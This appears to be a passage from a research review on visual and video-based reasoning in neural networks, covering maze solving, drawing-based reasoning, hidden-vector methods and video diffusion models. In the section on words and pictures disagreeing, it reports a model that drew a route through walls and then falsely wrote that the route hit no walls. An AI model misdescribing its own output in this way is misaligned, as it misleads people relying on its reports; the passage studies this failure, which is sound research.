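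It is less clear what such a network has learned. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) retested one of Bansal's networks. With 3,000 repetitions, it solved all their test mazes up to 99 × 99 cells. But in its training mazes, the starting cell always had only one open neighbour. When test mazes allowed several, accuracy on even 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. The network also failed on most mazes with loops, and more repetitions didn't help.

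Knutson and colleagues found that the network's output matched a method called dead-end filling in 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes. This method blocks off one dead end after another until only the route remains, and it can't remove a loop. But it works when the starting cell has several neighbours, and the network did not, so the network had learned only something close to it. Training on even a small share of mazes with loops made such networks much better at solving them, but not at solving larger mazes.

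When the intermediate frames are supplied, the researcher chooses the method. Colouring every reachable cell also works in mazes with loops, but Lotfi's mazes had no loops either, so the experiments don't show whether the trained model would carry out this method correctly in a different type of maze.

*AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) describes a transformer that develops its own intermediate images. The model predicts positions in a maze after a series of moves, using a memory laid out in two dimensions like the maze. It is never given examples of what this memory should contain. It reached perfect validation accuracy on four moves in 3 × 3 mazes and two moves in 4 × 4 mazes, while a similar model whose memory lacked this layout was far less accurate. These mazes are tiny, but the result suggests that a picture-like format can help even when training provides no intermediate images.

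### Do the stages improve on the final picture alone?

In *Flow-of-Thought*, a direct follow-up to Chain-of-Sketch, Baidachna and Pugeault (2026) replaced the separate frames with continuous motion. They trained a network to predict how a picture should change at each moment between the problem and the solution. For mazes of 9 × 9 cells, the network learned from pictures in which the shortest path gradually grows towards the goal.

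In the test, every path reached the goal without crossing a wall. The final drawing overlapped with the correct one by 97.5%, compared with 84.2% for the intermediate drawings. Later parts of the path appeared too early at a rate of 31.7%. A sequence that looks like step-by-step reasoning can therefore contain parts of the answer before the steps that should lead to them. The inductive model has less opportunity to do this because it must draw each frame from the previous one.

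Baidachna and Pugeault also trained networks to rotate flat shapes. One learned the whole motion, and a control learned only the end of each rotation. They then gave both networks two unfamiliar tests without further training. On 133 pairs of photographs taken from different viewpoints, the whole-motion network got 72.2% right and the control 63.9%. On 78 pairs of three-dimensional block figures, the whole-motion network got 61.5% right and the control 66.7%. The margins of error overlap in the first test, and in the second a single pair changes the score by more than a point. These results therefore do not clearly show that learning the stages helps with unfamiliar problems.

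That is consistent with the results on cycles, where extra frames made no difference on larger problems unless the model could build on them.

### Whole pictures or small glimpses

In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026) argue that repetition isn't enough if a model sees the whole picture at every step. They drew parity problems as switches scattered across an image, with arrows showing the order to visit them in. In a second task, some switches reversed the effect of later ones, so the order mattered. They trained models on 2 to 10 switches and tested them on up to 20.

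Madan and colleagues' successful model was a recurrent network that saw a small, sharp section of the image and a larger, blurred section around it. At each step it updated its memory and chose where to look next. It still worked well on problems with more switches than it had seen in training. When the same kind of network received the full, sharp image, it did equally well on problems of familiar length but much worse on longer ones. Madan and colleagues conclude that the full image lets a network learn shortcuts that depend on the number of switches.

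This seems to conflict with Chain-of-Sketch, where the inductive model sees an entire frame at every step and still solves harder problems. This may be because its frames change. The edge of the coloured area marks where the next step must happen, so the relevant part of the picture is always small. In Madan's experiment, the full image stayed the same, and the network had to keep track of its position.

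Another of their tests supports this reading. The researchers removed the arrows and let the network put a black dot on every switch it had visited. The dots made training much easier, and the network still handled more switches than it was trained on. A mark on the picture can serve as external memory even if it records only that a switch has been counted.

On the task where order mattered, transformers given the same series of glimpses did well on familiar lengths but failed on longer ones, so glimpses alone were not enough. These transformers could look back at all the earlier glimpses, as a text model with an ordinary scratchpad can. The successful network also had help during training, from ideal routes across the image and labels for each switch.

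### How general-purpose models did on such tasks

In the 2025 version of their paper, Lotfi and colleagues also tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, on cycles and rectangular mazes. The models received either no solved examples or four, and could reason in text but not use tools. The researchers report that the models performed poorly. They tried several image sizes and found that more detailed prompts tended to help, so careless prompting probably doesn't explain the poor results.

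These models are now old, but newer ones have had trouble with an even simpler skill. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to follow one wire in a drawing and name the coloured dots along it. None of the wires crossed or overlapped. Gemini 3 Flash got 76.7% of the sequences right, GPT-5.4 got 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 12.5%. Between 40% and 54% of the errors were jumps to a neighbouring wire.

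The researchers then wound a single spiral more and more tightly, without changing its length or the number of dots. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3%, while people stayed near 99%. More reasoning helped unevenly and took considerable extra computation, and instructions for tracing a line didn't solve the problem. Hong and colleagues found that in the smaller models they examined, information about where the line continued was already weaker in the part that processes the image. A written scratchpad can't make up for this if the model misreads the picture at every step.

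This makes the earlier tests harder to interpret. A general-purpose model may fail at the cycles task because it can't combine many connections, or because it loses track of a single line. Madan and colleagues saw both problems when they gave their switch tasks to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models often missed switches or misread arrows, but sometimes they seemed to have all the information and still got the wrong result.

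*Paint What You See* (2026) tested whether models could draw a path themselves, stroke by stroke. GPT-5.5 got a perfect score on a simple maze after undoing 25 strokes. On a harder maze, no model got further than about 5% of the way. Drawing and correcting a path therefore helps only if the model can see where the path should go.

### Where the frames come from

Running a model once per frame is slower than answering in a single pass, and the amount of computation grows with the difficulty of the problem. A smaller model can offset this, since thirteen passes through a model with 22 million parameters take roughly half as much computation as one pass through a model with 632 million.

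The need for correct frames is a greater obstacle. Lotfi and colleagues generated theirs with a program that already knew the solution, so these tasks don't need a neural network in practice. The tasks also have only one correct next frame at each step. A person solving a geometry problem could draw any of several useful lines, and a model trained to match one exact picture might produce a blurred average of them. Lotfi and colleagues suggest adding a random input, so that the model can commit to one possibility, or having it draw several candidates.

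Few datasets contain the drawings people make while solving real problems, so the researchers propose using videos of people working through geometry or other visual tasks. They also expect that models that read and produce both text and images could learn to sketch from a few examples in a prompt, or from rewards for correct answers.

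## Can larger multimodal models be taught to reason through images?

Lotfi and colleagues trained fairly small networks on one task at a time. Multimodal models, which work with both text and images, are usually much larger and can also describe their steps in words, so a high score after drawing is weak evidence that the pictures helped. A good comparison is a model that reasons in text, with the same training data and a similar amount of computation.

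The survey *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) gives the example of a geometry problem that becomes easier once the model adds an auxiliary line. One well-chosen drawing is enough for that problem, but in a maze, each picture of the route so far depends on the picture before it, as in an ordinary scratchpad. A model might learn to draw useful lines and still be unable to keep a maze correct over thirty pictures.

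### Drawing with code

Many multimodal models can read images but not produce them, though they can still draw by writing a program. In *Whiteboard-of-Thought*, Menon, Zemel and Vondrick told OpenAI's GPT-4o to visualise each question with a Python drawing library before answering. Software ran the code and returned the picture to the model. The method required no training or solved examples. One question described a letter made of a circle and a line running down from its right side. GPT-4o answered "b" when it reasoned in words and "q" when it drew the shape.

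The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the first three tasks, the model must recognise something drawn with typed characters. In the others, it follows directions along a grid or circle and names the object where they end.

| Task | Direct | Reasoning in words | Drawing with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19.6 | 21.6 | 66.0 |
| Words | 24.8 | 27.2 | 66.4 |
| Japanese characters | 1.1 | 1.1 | 73.8 |
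| Route on a circle | 14 | 25 | 41 |
| Route on hexagons | 3 | 8 | 61 |
| Route on triangles | 16 | 26 | 55 |
| Route on squares | 68 | 98 | 50 |
| Route on tilted squares | 63 | 51 | 52 |

To recognise a word or digit, the model needs one good picture, and it has to choose how to draw it. When the researchers simply turned the typed characters into an image, GPT-4o recognised only 22% of the words.

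The routes involve several dependent steps. Drawing helped a great deal on hexagons but halved the score on squares, where two coordinates in text are enough to record a position. How much the picture itself helped on hexagons is unclear, because running the program can also help track the position. Menon and colleagues did not compare drawing with a program that returns the final position as text, and they report scores by shape, not by length of route.

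They attributed 75% of the remaining errors on digits to misreading the picture, 21% to a poor drawing and 4% to code that failed to run. GPT-4o recognised only 80.8% of the handwritten digits even when it received the original images.

In *Visual Sketchpad* (2024), the model repeatedly writes a plan and a program that draws a sketch, and each sketch becomes part of the input for the next plan. *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (2025) uses the same system, which keeps earlier pictures available when it adds a new one. The model can also call specialised tools, such as one that looks for small objects by moving a window across the image. The paper uses programs to draw because image generators still had trouble with fine details.

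### Drawing the result of each move

A unified multimodal model both reads and generates text and images, so it can draw without a program. Some of these models represent a picture as a series of tokens from a fixed list and generate it much as they generate a sentence. In *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model, Anole-7B, on three puzzles. In each, the model receives a picture of a grid and a list of moves, seven to nine on average, and must predict the outcome. In Maze, the moves lead to one of four marked places. In MiniBehavior, an agent has to carry a printer to a table, and in FrozenLake, an agent has to cross a lake without falling into a hole. After describing each move, the model draws the resulting grid.

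Ordinary training doesn't take into account that some image tokens look almost alike, so a wrong token can be nearly right or badly wrong. The researchers therefore added a penalty for every image token,

Σⱼ P(j) · D(j, correct token),

where P(j) is the probability that the model gives to token j, and D measures how different the two tokens look. In Maze, this raised the share of pictures with the agent in the right place from 63.9% to 93.4%. The share of correct answers rose from 74.7% to 93.0%.

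Each model in the next table is a version of Anole-7B fine-tuned on the same puzzles. The third model learned from solutions that contained pictures, but its own pictures were not scored during training, and it answered in text.

| Method | Maze | MiniBehavior | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 71.7% | 72.5% | 77.9% |
| Words, with the layout and positions as coordinates | 97.9% | 98.1% | 61.5% |
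| Pictures in training only | 86.8% | 84.1% | 64.6% |
| Words and generated pictures | 93.0% | 95.1% | 85.6% |

Reasoning in words worked better than generating pictures on two of the three puzzles, even though generating pictures takes more computation. This supports an objection in *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) that models can solve mazes well enough without intermediate pictures.

On FrozenLake, 90.8% of the errors in the text solutions came from wrong coordinates for the holes, so the model had misread the lake before it followed any moves. The text model's accuracy fell from 94.0% on 3 × 3 grids to 39.1% on 6 × 6 grids, while the model that drew pictures stayed above 83% at every size. Drawing probably helped mainly because the model no longer had to translate the whole scene into text. Training included all these grid sizes, so the experiment does not test problems longer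 than those in training.

The researchers also gave the generated pictures to GPT-4o, which raised its FrozenLake score from 46.6% to 80.2%. But those pictures came from the model trained on the puzzle and already contained the result of every move, so GPT-4o only had to read them.

### Planning without words

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) removed text entirely in *Visual Planning*. They used a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned only from images and video frames. It received a picture of one of the same three puzzles, but now had to find the route itself and draw every step. A program worked out each move by comparing successive pictures. A solution counted as correct only if it was valid and as short as possible.

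One version of the model learned by imitating shortest routes. Another first learned from random walks to draw possible moves, then improved through reinforcement learning, during which it drew ten candidates for the next picture at each step. A candidate received a reward of 1 if it brought the agent closer to the goal, 0 if the move was allowed but did not help, and −5 if it broke the rules. Random walks were a better starting point than shortest routes because a model that imitates shortest routes tends to draw the same move ten times, so all ten candidates receive the same reward and the model learns nothing.

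| Model | FrozenLake | Maze | MiniBehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning in text, no training on the puzzles | 72.0% | 21.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, imitation, answers in text | 68.6% | 60.9% | 31.3% |
| Image model, imitation | 75.4% | 59.0% | 33.8% |
| Image model, reinforcement learning | 91.6% | 74.5% | 75.8% |

After imitation training, the image and text models did about equally well. On FrozenLake, the text model reached 74.4% when it wrote out the coordinates first, one point below the image model. The gap became large with reinforcement learning, which did not help the text model. On FrozenLake, it scored 54.4% with the same type of reward as the image model and 60.1% with a different one, both below its score after imitation.

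Xu and colleagues blame errors in translating the picture into words, but the two models were also trained differently. The image model got feedback on each new picture, whereas the text model received one combined reward for a complete plan. Under the first type of reward, two plans with the same number of good moves earned the same amount, even if those moves came in a different order. The image model also had a first training stage on about 171,000 pairs of FrozenLake pictures, with no equivalent for the text model. Training on these pairs was not enough for a model to learn planning. A model that learned from them before imitating shortest routes did worse on 6 × 6 grids than one trained by imitation alone (33.2% versus 58.0%).

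The reward depends on a program that knows the distance from every cell to the goal. The reward therefore gives much the same help as step supervision, but the model can try different moves instead of copying one route.

The models solved few grids larger than those they were trained on. After training on FrozenLake grids of up to 6 × 6 cells, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 82.4% of new 6 × 6 grids but only 20.4% of 7 × 7 grids. It solved 10.0% of 7 × 7 mazes and 0.4% of 9 × 9 MiniBehavior grids. The imitation model solved 9.6% of the larger FrozenLake grids, 9.2% of the mazes and none of the MiniBehavior grids. Both models may have had trouble drawing the larger grids, so these results don't prove that they failed to learn how to plan. Every picture has 256 tokens, which leaves about seven per cell in a 6 × 6 grid and five in a 7 × 7 grid. The researchers report no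 text results for the larger grids.

### Making a better view

Training on worked solutions with pictures requires someone to design suitable pictures. ThinkMorph, a unified model from 2025, learned from solutions for four types of task, each with its own kind of picture. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (Gu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reduced this work by adding a stage that needs only ordinary images. A program damages an image, for instance by shuffling its pieces, removing the colour or adding noise. Without any instructions, the model has to describe the damaged image, generate a repaired one and describe the result. The researchers made about 271,000 such examples. A second stage used about 180,000 questions whose solutions contained helpful pictures, such as an enlarged detail or a view from above.

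In one test question, one photograph shows a bottle and another shows a wooden wall, and the model must work out where the bottle is for someone facing the wall. The trained model joins the photographs into a panorama and correctly answers that the bottle is on the right. Like an auxiliary line, this single picture provides most of the solution.

The main model was a trained version of BAGEL, a unified model with 7 billion parameters. Across twelve benchmarks, it scored 11.3 points higher on average than the original BAGEL did when reasoning in text. This comparison overstates the improvement because the original often ran out of space before answering. On the four benchmarks that require imagining a scene from other viewpoints, the original scored 25.4% when reasoning in text and 36.4% when answering directly, while the trained model scored 43.3%.

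Compared with direct answers, the average gain is 9.1 points across all twelve benchmarks and 6.9 points on those four. Most of the 6.9 comes from MindCube, which is related to the training data. On the two of the four that are unrelated to it, the trained model scored slightly below the original model's direct answers.

The repair exercises made the second stage more effective. Models that did the exercises first scored 6.5 points higher on average across three benchmarks than models that had only the same amount of training on questions, though they had received more training in total. The main comparisons don't include a model trained on the same questions with text solutions, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the pictures.

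Gu and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by having the model answer each of 150 test questions eight times. On questions it answered both with and without drawing a picture, it was right 31.3% of the time with a picture and 18.5% without one. It also made more errors when its pictures had serious defects. But the model controlled when it drew, so the attempts with pictures may have differed from the others in other ways. Using a picture also seems to require training. Before training, BAGEL scored 41.2% on a set of spatial questions when it had to generate a picture, and only 42.0% when the researchers supplied the correct one.

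Generating pictures is slow. On a test of finding small details, reusing some of the computation reduced the average time from about 62 seconds to 21 without lowering accuracy. The original BAGEL took 44 seconds to reason in text.

Mental rotation is another task where a new view can help. Baidachna and Pugeault tested whether a network could tell if one flat shape was a rotated copy of another or of its mirror image. Their network got 100% right on Tetris-like shapes and 99% on coloured shapes, while GPT-5.6, without training on the task, scored 72% and 98%. But the researchers had built in a search that rotates both the shape and its mirror image to 36 angles and picks the closest match. This search is parallel because no angle depends on the result for another.

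### When words and pictures disagree

A model that alternates between words and pictures can make a mistake each time it switches. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a maze. The model planned a route in words but drew a different one that passed through walls. It then wrote that the drawn route hit no walls and that it had reached the goal, and this false description hid the error in the drawing.

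To make this less likely, the researchers trained separate versions of BAGEL on four puzzles, with about 8,000 original solutions for each. They replaced some correct pictures with wrong ones and taught the model to point out the error, then either redraw the picture or continue from what it should have shown. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded pictures that matched the model's written instructions.

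In Sokoban, the model has to push boxes onto targets. In the object puzzles, it has to answer questions about a scene after several changes, and in ball tracking, it has to work out where a ball ends up after a series of reflections.

| Model | Sokoban | Maze | Objects | Ball tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 16.7% | 10.1% | 45.3% | 29.3% |
| ThinkMorph without pictures | 22.2% | 5.1% | 65.3% | 37.3% |
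| ThinkMorph with pictures | 18.3% | 8.9% | 69.3% | 48.0% |
| BAGEL after training with wrong pictures | 43.7% | 67.1% | 87.7% | 70.3% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 70.6% | 90.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.7% | 97.5% | 93.3% | 77.3% |

The two ThinkMorph rows are the clearest test of whether drawing helps, because they use the same model. Drawing pictures raised scores by almost 11 points on ball tracking and about 4 on the mazes and object puzzles, but lowered them by 4 on Sokoban.

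The new training produced much larger gains, but its first stage also taught the puzzles. The table has no model trained on the same puzzles in words, or with only correct pictures. The second stage, which improved only the drawing, added about 4 points on average. After it, only 61% of the Sokoban pictures matched their instructions, so a solution with several pictures is likely to contain a wrong one. The results aren't broken down by puzzle length. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model without this training, did better on all four puzzles.

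### Hidden vectors in place of pictures

A generated picture contains many details that the next step doesn't need. Ko, Kim and Kang (October 2026) replace each intermediate picture with a few hidden vectors in their system, *Oddin*. They built it from SenseNova-U1.5, a unified model with one part for understanding and another for generating images, and tested it on seven puzzles whose answer is an image, such as the final position in a sliding puzzle.

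The researchers had the original model solve the puzzles with words and pictures and kept 17,051 solutions with a correct final image. They then replaced each intermediate picture with four trainable vectors. Training compares the new model's final image with the correct one, and its word predictions with those of the original model, which still receives the intermediate pictures. It also teaches the new model when to use these vectors and when to draw the answer, but it never compares the vectors with the pictures they replaced.

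The same four vectors enter the model at every step, which makes them similar to filler dots. But *Oddin* also writes words between the groups of vectors, and those words can carry a result from one step to the next.

| Task | Words only | Words and intermediate pictures | *Oddin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 3% | 52% | 68% |
| Spinning objects | 8% | 70% | 80% |
| Dot to dot | 10% | 63% | 49% |
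| Rotation puzzle | 59% | 64% | 97% |
| Object tracking | 61% | 37% | 44% |
| Domino chain | 74% | 53% | 76% |
| Sliding puzzle | 56% | 25% | 43% |
| Average | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Tokens per problem | 1,209 | 8,860 | 1,421 |

The original model generated almost eight pictures per problem, while *Oddin* generated only the final one and used 84% fewer tokens. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret, because only *Oddin* received additional training on these tasks. The researchers did not train a version with pictures, or one with only words, on the same successful solutions. They also chose tasks on which the original model already succeeded more than 20% of the time with pictures.

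The hidden vectors affect the answer. When Ko and colleagues kept the model from using them while it drew the final image, accuracy fell to nearly zero on spinning objects, dot to dot and the sliding puzzle. On dot to dot, *Oddin* did worse than the model with pictures, perhaps because four vectors don't preserve exact positions well enough. The researchers don't report how accuracy changes with the number of steps.

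Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *UniVLR*, replaced the written reasoning as well. For each training question, a program puts the reasoning text and any helpful images together on one canvas, like a page of notes. The model's image encoder turns the canvas into a grid of vectors, which the researchers average down to 24. The model learns to predict these vectors one after another. If z is the correct vector, ẑ is the prediction and d is their length, the penalty for each is

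(1/d)‖ẑ − z‖² + 1 − cos(ẑ, z),

after both vectors have been normalised. The first term measures the distance between them, and the rest measures the difference in direction. When the model answers a new question, there is no canvas. It produces 12 vectors, using each as the next input, and then gives its answer in words. This is similar to Coconut, except that *UniVLR* takes its vectors from a middle layer, which worked better than the last layer in the researchers' tests.

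*UniVLR* averaged 68.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 64.7% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 63.4% for a version with ordinary fine-tuning. So extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Several earlier methods that combine hidden vectors with written reasoning used 190 to 270 tokens per question. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the 12 vectors with zeros, accuracy on questions about several objects in very large images fell from 58.8% to 53.2%, close to the original model's 51.8%.

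These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can find and compare details in an image, and few of their questions require a long chain of dependent steps. When the researchers varied the number of hidden vectors from 0 to 36, accuracy usually peaked at a moderate number and then levelled off or fell. They did not test whether longer problems need more vectors. On two of the four benchmarks, *UniVLR* scored below DeepEyes, a model that uses tools to enlarge parts of the image.

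## Do the frames of a generated video act as reasoning steps?

A video model produces 192 frames for an eight-second clip, each slightly different from the last, whereas a multimodal model that draws while it reasons usually produces a few pictures per problem. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed that a video model can solve a problem by changing the picture a little in every frame, as a language model does by adding words. They called this "chain-of-frames". *Thinking with Video* (2025) extended the idea to written questions, including school mathematics, using OpenAI's video model Sora 2.

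If frames act as reasoning steps, a video is a scratchpad with very small steps. A scratchpad works because the model computes each step from earlier ones that it can no longer change, but a video can show events in order even if the model did not compute them in that order.

### Mazes for Veo 3

Wiedemer and colleagues tested Google's Veo 3 without training it on their tasks. For mazes, the model received a picture of the maze as its first frame and an instruction to slide a red circle along the white path to a green circle. A program followed the red circle through the clip. An attempt failed if the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved.

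With ten attempts per maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes at least once. Its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14% and often made an illegal move early in the clip. Counting the best of ten attempts is a lenient measure, because a model with a 14% chance of success on each attempt would reach 78% if all the mazes were equally hard and the attempts independent.

Comparisons with two other models give mixed evidence on whether Veo 3's frames act as reasoning steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning in text, beat Veo 3 on small mazes made of typed characters but fell behind on 9 × 9 mazes, and it generally struggled when it received the maze as an image. Wiedemer and colleagues see this as an advantage of working step by step in pictures. However, Google's image editor Nano Banana, which draws the whole route in a single edit, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes, so at least those mazes don't require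 intermediate frames. Nano Banana failed on all the irregular ones.

### Reaching the goal by breaking the rules

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning via Video*, compared video models on five types of maze. They also fine-tuned Wan2.2, an open video model from Alibaba, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer the same mazes in text. The table gives results for three of the types, in percent. "Goal" means the moving object reached the goal, and "shortest" means it followed the shortest route exactly.

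| Model | Regular: goal | Regular: shortest | Curved paths: goal | Curved paths: shortest | Sokoban: goal | Sokoban: shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 75.0 | 1.4 | 72.2 | 5.6 | 43.1 | 4.2 |
| Veo 3.1 Pro | 47.2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 4.2 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| Wan2.2, fine-tuned | 76.4 | 33.3 | 69.4 | 56.9 | 69.4 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned, in text | 52.8 | 12.5 | 34.7 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 29.8 |

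The "goal" scores don't measure whether the object obeyed the rules on the way. In many failed videos, it broke through a wall or disappeared and reappeared somewhere else, and sometimes the maze changed. The "shortest" scores are too strict, because a legal detour counts as a failure.

Fine-tuning helped the video model a great deal, and some of the gain carried over to harder problems. After training only on easy mazes with curved paths, it found the shortest route in 54.2% of the hard ones. With regular mazes, the same kind of training left it at 0% on the hard ones. Wan and colleagues conclude that video reasoning works better than text reasoning, but on Sokoban the text model found the shortest solution about seven times as often as the video model. Sokoban is also the only one of the five tasks in which a move changes the layout for later moves.

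Taking the best of 16 attempts improved the fine-tuned model's results on curved paths by roughly 10 to 20%. In practice, this requires a program that can recognise a correct solution, and it doesn't make a model reliable on much longer problems. The hardest test in *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning* (2026) uses routes of typically 136 to 153 cells, longer than any in training. The best of 20 attempts was right only 0.7% of the time.

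Broader tests also show a large gap between video models and people. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* that the models handled short, local changes fairly well but struggled with long causal chains and strict geometry. On VBVR-Bench, a set of visual reasoning tasks scored out of 1, people score 0.974, Sora 2 scores 0.546 and Veo 3.1 scores 0.480.

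### Why the frames have no order of computation

Most video models are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a video over a series of denoising steps. During training, the software mixes a real clip x₀ with noise ε:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε.

The clip is clean at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the clip to the noise. To generate a video, it starts from pure noise and moves in the opposite direction, often in about 50 steps.

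In the usual design, x₀ is the entire clip, and attention connects every frame with every other. Frame 150 can influence frame 20 as easily as the other way round. The model finishes all the frames together, so it has no completed early frame from which to compute a later one.

### Does the solution form during denoising?

In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that the reasoning happens across the denoising steps rather than across the frames. At any step, subtracting the predicted noise gives the model's current guess at the finished video. In a maze, the early guesses showed several routes at once, and all but one gradually faded. The researchers inspected 200 examples by hand and saw competing solutions of this kind in 72% of them.

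They also disrupted the denoising process in a version of Wan2.2 trained on reasoning tasks, which normally scored 0.685 on VBVR-Bench. Replacing the whole clip with noise at one denoising step lowered the score to below 0.3. Replacing one frame with noise at every step lowered it much less, because the model could restore that frame from its neighbours. If the frames formed a chain of reasoning, damage to one would have spoiled those after it, so this is good evidence against chain-of-frames in such models. The evidence for a chain of denoising steps is weaker, because the first disruption destroyed every frame at once, while the second left almost all of them intact.

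Other experiments suggest that the later denoising steps rarely change the solution. According to *Video Models Reason Early* (2026), the route through a maze at the fifth step usually matches the final one, and the remaining steps mostly sharpen the picture. *VGI-Bench* (2026) tracked the visible solution in four open models. The solution did change during denoising, but almost never to a correct one, and it stayed the same 90.6% of the time over the second half. Wang and colleagues describe cases in which a model corrected itself, for example by adding a cube that was missing from a rotated set, but these seem to be exceptions.

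### Chains of collisions

A maze has a fixed layout, so a model may find the route without working through the moves one by one. *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models* (Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with fewer shortcuts. Five balls bounce in a box without friction, and each collision affects which balls collide next. The model receives the first five frames and generates the rest. A control version has only one ball, whose position at any time follows directly from a formula.

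To score a frame, the researchers measured the balls' positions and speeds five frames earlier, ran a simulator forward from there, and compared the simulator's result with the frame. A model could therefore score well even if its clip had drifted from the correct one, as long as the balls kept moving correctly.

With five balls, models that denoised all frames together made larger errors as the clips got longer. Models that generated the frames in order made smaller errors, which hardly grew. With one ball, the two designs did equally well at every length, so length alone did not cause the errors. More denoising steps helped up to about 50, but further increases, up to 200, brought no consistent improvement. Adding layers helped more than making them wider.

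The researchers explain this with a short argument. If the first frames allow only one possible future, a perfectly trained network can predict it from any noisy version of the clip, because

x₀ = xₜ − t(ε − x₀).

The network outputs the term in brackets, so a single run gives the whole video and the other denoising steps add nothing. A diffusion model can therefore predict such a future perfectly only if its network could do so in one forward pass. One pass can only solve problems in TC0, and most theorists believe that predicting many colliding balls is not one of them. An imperfect network can still use extra steps to improve a rough guess, which may be why the first 50 steps help.

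Longer clips may help for a different reason, by giving the model more room for parallel work. *Thinking in Frames* (2026) reports that increasing the number of frames from 81 to as many as 121 improved navigation in larger mazes and on longer routes. With more frames, a model could stop, turn around and correct its path where one with fewer frames ran into a wall. The extra frames brought no significant gain on tangrams, where the model has to fit flat shapes together. If a model denoises all its frames together, additional frames work somewhat like the dots in the 3SUM experiment, which didn't allow more sequential steps.

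### Generating the frames in order

A video model can also finish one frame, or a small group of frames, before it starts the next. In *S2PD*, Hu, Olmeda Reino and Tewari (2026) compared this approach with joint denoising on games and simulations by counting the rule violations in each clip the models generated. A program produced new training clips continuously, so the models could not run out of examples.

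| Game | All frames together | In order (range of three methods) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 51.0 | 4.6 to 12.3 |
| Snake | 47.2 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| 2048 | 47.9 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| Conway's Game of Life | 9.4 | 0.0 to 0.5 |

These numbers measure only whether each position follows legally from the one before, so a terrible chess move counts as correct if the rules allow it.

Generating frames in order is slower, and small errors can build up because the model continues from its own frames. *S2PD* therefore generates frames in order only for the first four of ten denoising steps, when the clip is still mostly noise, and runs the other six on all frames together. Four steps are enough, which is consistent with the finding that models settle on a solution early.

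*ViDecide* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order also helps with planning. Its first set of tasks includes two puzzles from *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Sokoban and FlowFree. In FlowFree, the player connects pairs of coloured dots so that the paths fill the whole grid. A second set has six planning tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, and in a third, a two-armed robot rearranges blocks. A fine-tuned model's solution counts only if every move is legal and the video ends at the goal.

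| Model | FlowFree | Sokoban | Six planning tasks | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, no training on the tasks | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Seedance 2.5, no training on the tasks | 0.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 6.7% |
| Wan2.2, all frames together | 1.1% | 50.8% | 22.3% | 42.6% |
| Wan2.2, in order, eight units at a time | 28.5% | 75.0% | 57.8% | 73.9% |
| Wan2.2, in order, one unit at a time | 77.9% | 83.0% | 74.8% | 70.1% |
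| The better version in order, after correction | 84.4% | 90.8% | 82.2% | 78.0% |

A unit is a short group of frames that Wan2.2 compresses together. The three versions of Wan2.2 above the last row had the same training data and budget, so the differences between them come from how they generate the video. Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.5, a recent commercial model from ByteDance, did poorly even though the researchers ignored minor errors in their videos. The researchers tested these two models on only 20 to 30 problems from each set, so small differences between their scores mean little.

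The models that work in order also learn when to stop, which they signal with a red border, much as a language model outputs an end token. They also solved some puzzles larger than those in training. After learning Sokoban with at most three boxes, the model that generated one unit at a time solved 51% of puzzles with four boxes and 37% with five, compared with 0% and 2% for the joint model.

For the correction stage, the researchers went back to a point shortly before a failed move and let the model try again until it succeeded. They then trained it to produce the successful move from the same random noise that had led to the mistake. This raised the score on four boxes to 74%. On FlowFree, the model scored 84.4% when trained on its own successful attempts, compared with 48.2% when trained on a solver's corrections.

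Zhang and colleagues also trained the model more on very noisy clips, where the next move isn't visible and the model must infer it. With the robot, this raised accuracy from 33.3% under Wan2.2's default setting to 73.9%.

The comparison excludes mazes because every fine-tuned version, including the joint one, solved more than 98% of them. So although mazes are the example most often used to support chain-of-frames, solving them does not show that a model computes its frames in order.

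Generating frames in time order isn't always best either. Diaz Chao and colleagues point out that the steps needed to solve a maze or puzzle may not follow the order in which the solution appears on screen. In Sokoban, for example, the right first push can depend on where a box has to go much later. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) proposes making a rough plan for the whole video before generating the frames in order. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the method scored 63.9% with the robot, well above joint denoising, but only 11.6% on FlowFree.

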